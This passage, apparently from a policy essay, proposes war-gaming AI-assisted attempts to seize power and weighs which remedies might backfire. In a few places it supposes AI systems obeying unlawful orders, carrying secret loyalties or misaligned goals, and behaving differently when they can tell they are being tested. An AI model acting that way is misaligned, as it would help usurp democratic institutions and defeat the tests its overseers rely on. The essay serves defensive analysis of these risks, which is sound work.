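The organizers would also have to split the federal government among more players. In 2020 a single team of two or three people played every civil servant, soldier and political appointee. In this exercise, a prosecutor, a base commander and an inspector general would each decide without knowing what the others had chosen. Singh's research suggests that officers' beliefs about one another can determine the outcome, and having one team play all of them would hide this.

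AI researchers would run the automated posts, following instructions hidden from the other players. In one game the systems might obey the president, in another refuse a fixed list of orders, and in a third follow the advice of the Justice Department's lawyers. The other players would see only the contracts, test results and logs that outsiders could realistically obtain. A real AI model could play some of the posts, though it might behave differently if it could tell it was in a game.

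| Participants | What they bring | A result that should change their plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coup scholars | Knowledge of how officers and officials decide whom to follow | Human commanders give in as soon as the automated systems obey, so tests of those systems have to be public before a crisis |
| Litigators | Draft court orders and realistic estimates of how long judges take | Orders arrive after the agents have left with the ballots, so lawyers should challenge contracts earlier |
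| Election experts | The timetable for counting, auditing and certifying votes | A faster audit protects the result more often than a lawsuit does, so money should go to audit staff |
| AI researchers | Knowledge of how systems follow instructions and what records they keep | Nobody can tell obedient systems from law-following ones using the available records, so access for testers comes first |

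The organizers should run the same crisis with people in every post, to see what difference the AI makes. Even sixteen games, four times as many as the Transition Integrity Project ran, could leave the answer unclear. For example, the ballots might stay safe in six of eight games with human officials and in two of eight with AI. If automation made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 13% of the time. The exercise would be more useful for finding a missing phone number, a legal power nobody holds or a test nobody is allowed to perform than for estimating the chance of a coup.

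Participants in the exercise should not have to invent better ways to seize power. The person playing the president could read orders from a fixed script, and the organizers could publish how institutions responded without including a guide to the most effective orders.

### How this work could do harm

The 80,000 Hours profile warns that efforts to prevent power concentration could easily backfire. They might alert people who stand to gain from concentrated power and lead them to organize against the remedies. This happened on a small scale in 2020. Seven weeks after the Transition Integrity Project published its report, the conservative group Judicial Watch responded with a bulletin titled *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020). The report made this easier because it described a game in which the team playing Biden's campaign withdrew its concession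 and encouraged western states to secede, which a reader could mistake for a real plan if they saw it out of context.

Public warnings could also give ideas to people who want power. The vice president's supposed right to choose between electors appeared in the project's report five months before Trump's lawyers relied on it, though they may not have got the idea there, since legal scholars had discussed the question earlier. A president or the head of an AI company can pay for private advice, while legislators, judges and soldiers need public information to coordinate. Explaining the general danger therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers. It is harder to justify publishing a detailed account of which safeguards are weakest and how to get round them.

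The most worrying possibility is a scramble, in which people try to seize power because they expect someone else to. Suppose a faction values continued power-sharing at 100 points, an attempt to seize power at 60 because it might fail, and a rival's takeover at zero. It will wait as long as it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to wait too. If alarming reports lower that estimate from 90% to 50%, the faction will try to seize power, even though the rival has done nothing.

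Better safeguards would change that calculation. If audits and divided command reduced the value of an attempt from 60 points to 30, the faction would still wait at 50% confidence. This suggests that groups should announce a danger together with a measure that makes an attempt harder. It also suggests that "everyone is planning a coup", which is untrue, is a particularly bad message.

Finally, a remedy may weaken one potential usurper and strengthen another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Conversely, if Congress stopped agencies from building or running AI themselves, the government might depend entirely on a company with an unelected chief executive.

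### Remedies that divide the allies

People who agree about the danger can still want incompatible remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on a company leader's chances | Effect on a president's chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government control of AI companies | Much lower | Higher, unless Congress and the courts share control |
| Strong models that anyone can download | Lower, because rivals have them too | Mixed, because critics gain tools but no supplier can refuse the government |
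| A halt to more advanced AI | Lower while the halt lasts | Lower if it binds the government, higher if it exempts the military |

Government control of AI companies appeals to people who mainly fear a reckless or power-hungry company. A civil-liberties lawyer who has fought secret surveillance for years is likely to think it would give the next president too much power. Both could accept a narrower arrangement in which outside inspectors can examine a company's systems but no official can direct how those systems are used.

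They also disagree about wide access. Some safety researchers fear the misuse of open models and think a single developer would be safer because it wouldn't need to cut corners to stay ahead. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously but replies that there are other ways to manage those risks, and that competing to become that developer could make people more reckless. It suggests sharing capabilities widely when that is safe and otherwise giving them to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. This is a sensible compromise, but someone still has to choose the trusted parties, and a president who chose all of them would gain a great deal from it.

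A halt would give legislatures and courts more time to prepare, but would do less about systems that already exist. Enforcing it would also require inspecting data centres, and the inspectors would learn a lot about who was using AI and for what. The most dangerous version would stop companies but let the armed forces continue in secret, because that would give the head of government the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

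An alliance doesn't have to settle all this. Checks for secret loyalties make it harder for either a person or a misaligned AI system to corrupt a model's goals, so people can support them for different reasons. The same is true of whistleblower protections. Groups could work together on both while openly opposing each other on a halt.

### Making harm less likely

80,000 Hours advises people to be aware of how their work could backfire, and to work on something else if they lack good judgement on such questions or have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback. The advice is reasonable but hard to apply, because people with poor judgement seldom know it. It could also discourage outsiders and leave the subject to the small, like-minded community that Ngo criticized. Asking a sceptic from another field or political party to review a plan would be a better test than asking people to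 assess themselves.

The profile also recommends less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Milder words may keep a Republican legislator or a company lawyer willing to talk. But a broad term can hide what a proposal is for, and a contract clause has to be exact. A group could use the milder words in public and still write an exact clause, such as one that forbids an AI system from obstructing a session of the legislature.

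The strongest suggestion for joint work is to prefer projects that are hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits, over detailed descriptions of how someone might take power. But if a single agency under the president carried out the audits, it could learn the weaknesses of every leading AI system and threaten companies that refused to cooperate. Several auditors who report to both Congress and the executive would be safer, though Congress would have to fund them and protect them from dismissal.

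Before backing a remedy, groups could work out who would gain power if it succeeded completely, first with a president they distrust in office and then with a chief executive they distrust running the leading AI company. A proposal to let the defence secretary switch off any company's AI would give more power to the president, though not to the chief executive. Requiring a judge's approval within a day would help, provided the system stayed on if the judge refused.
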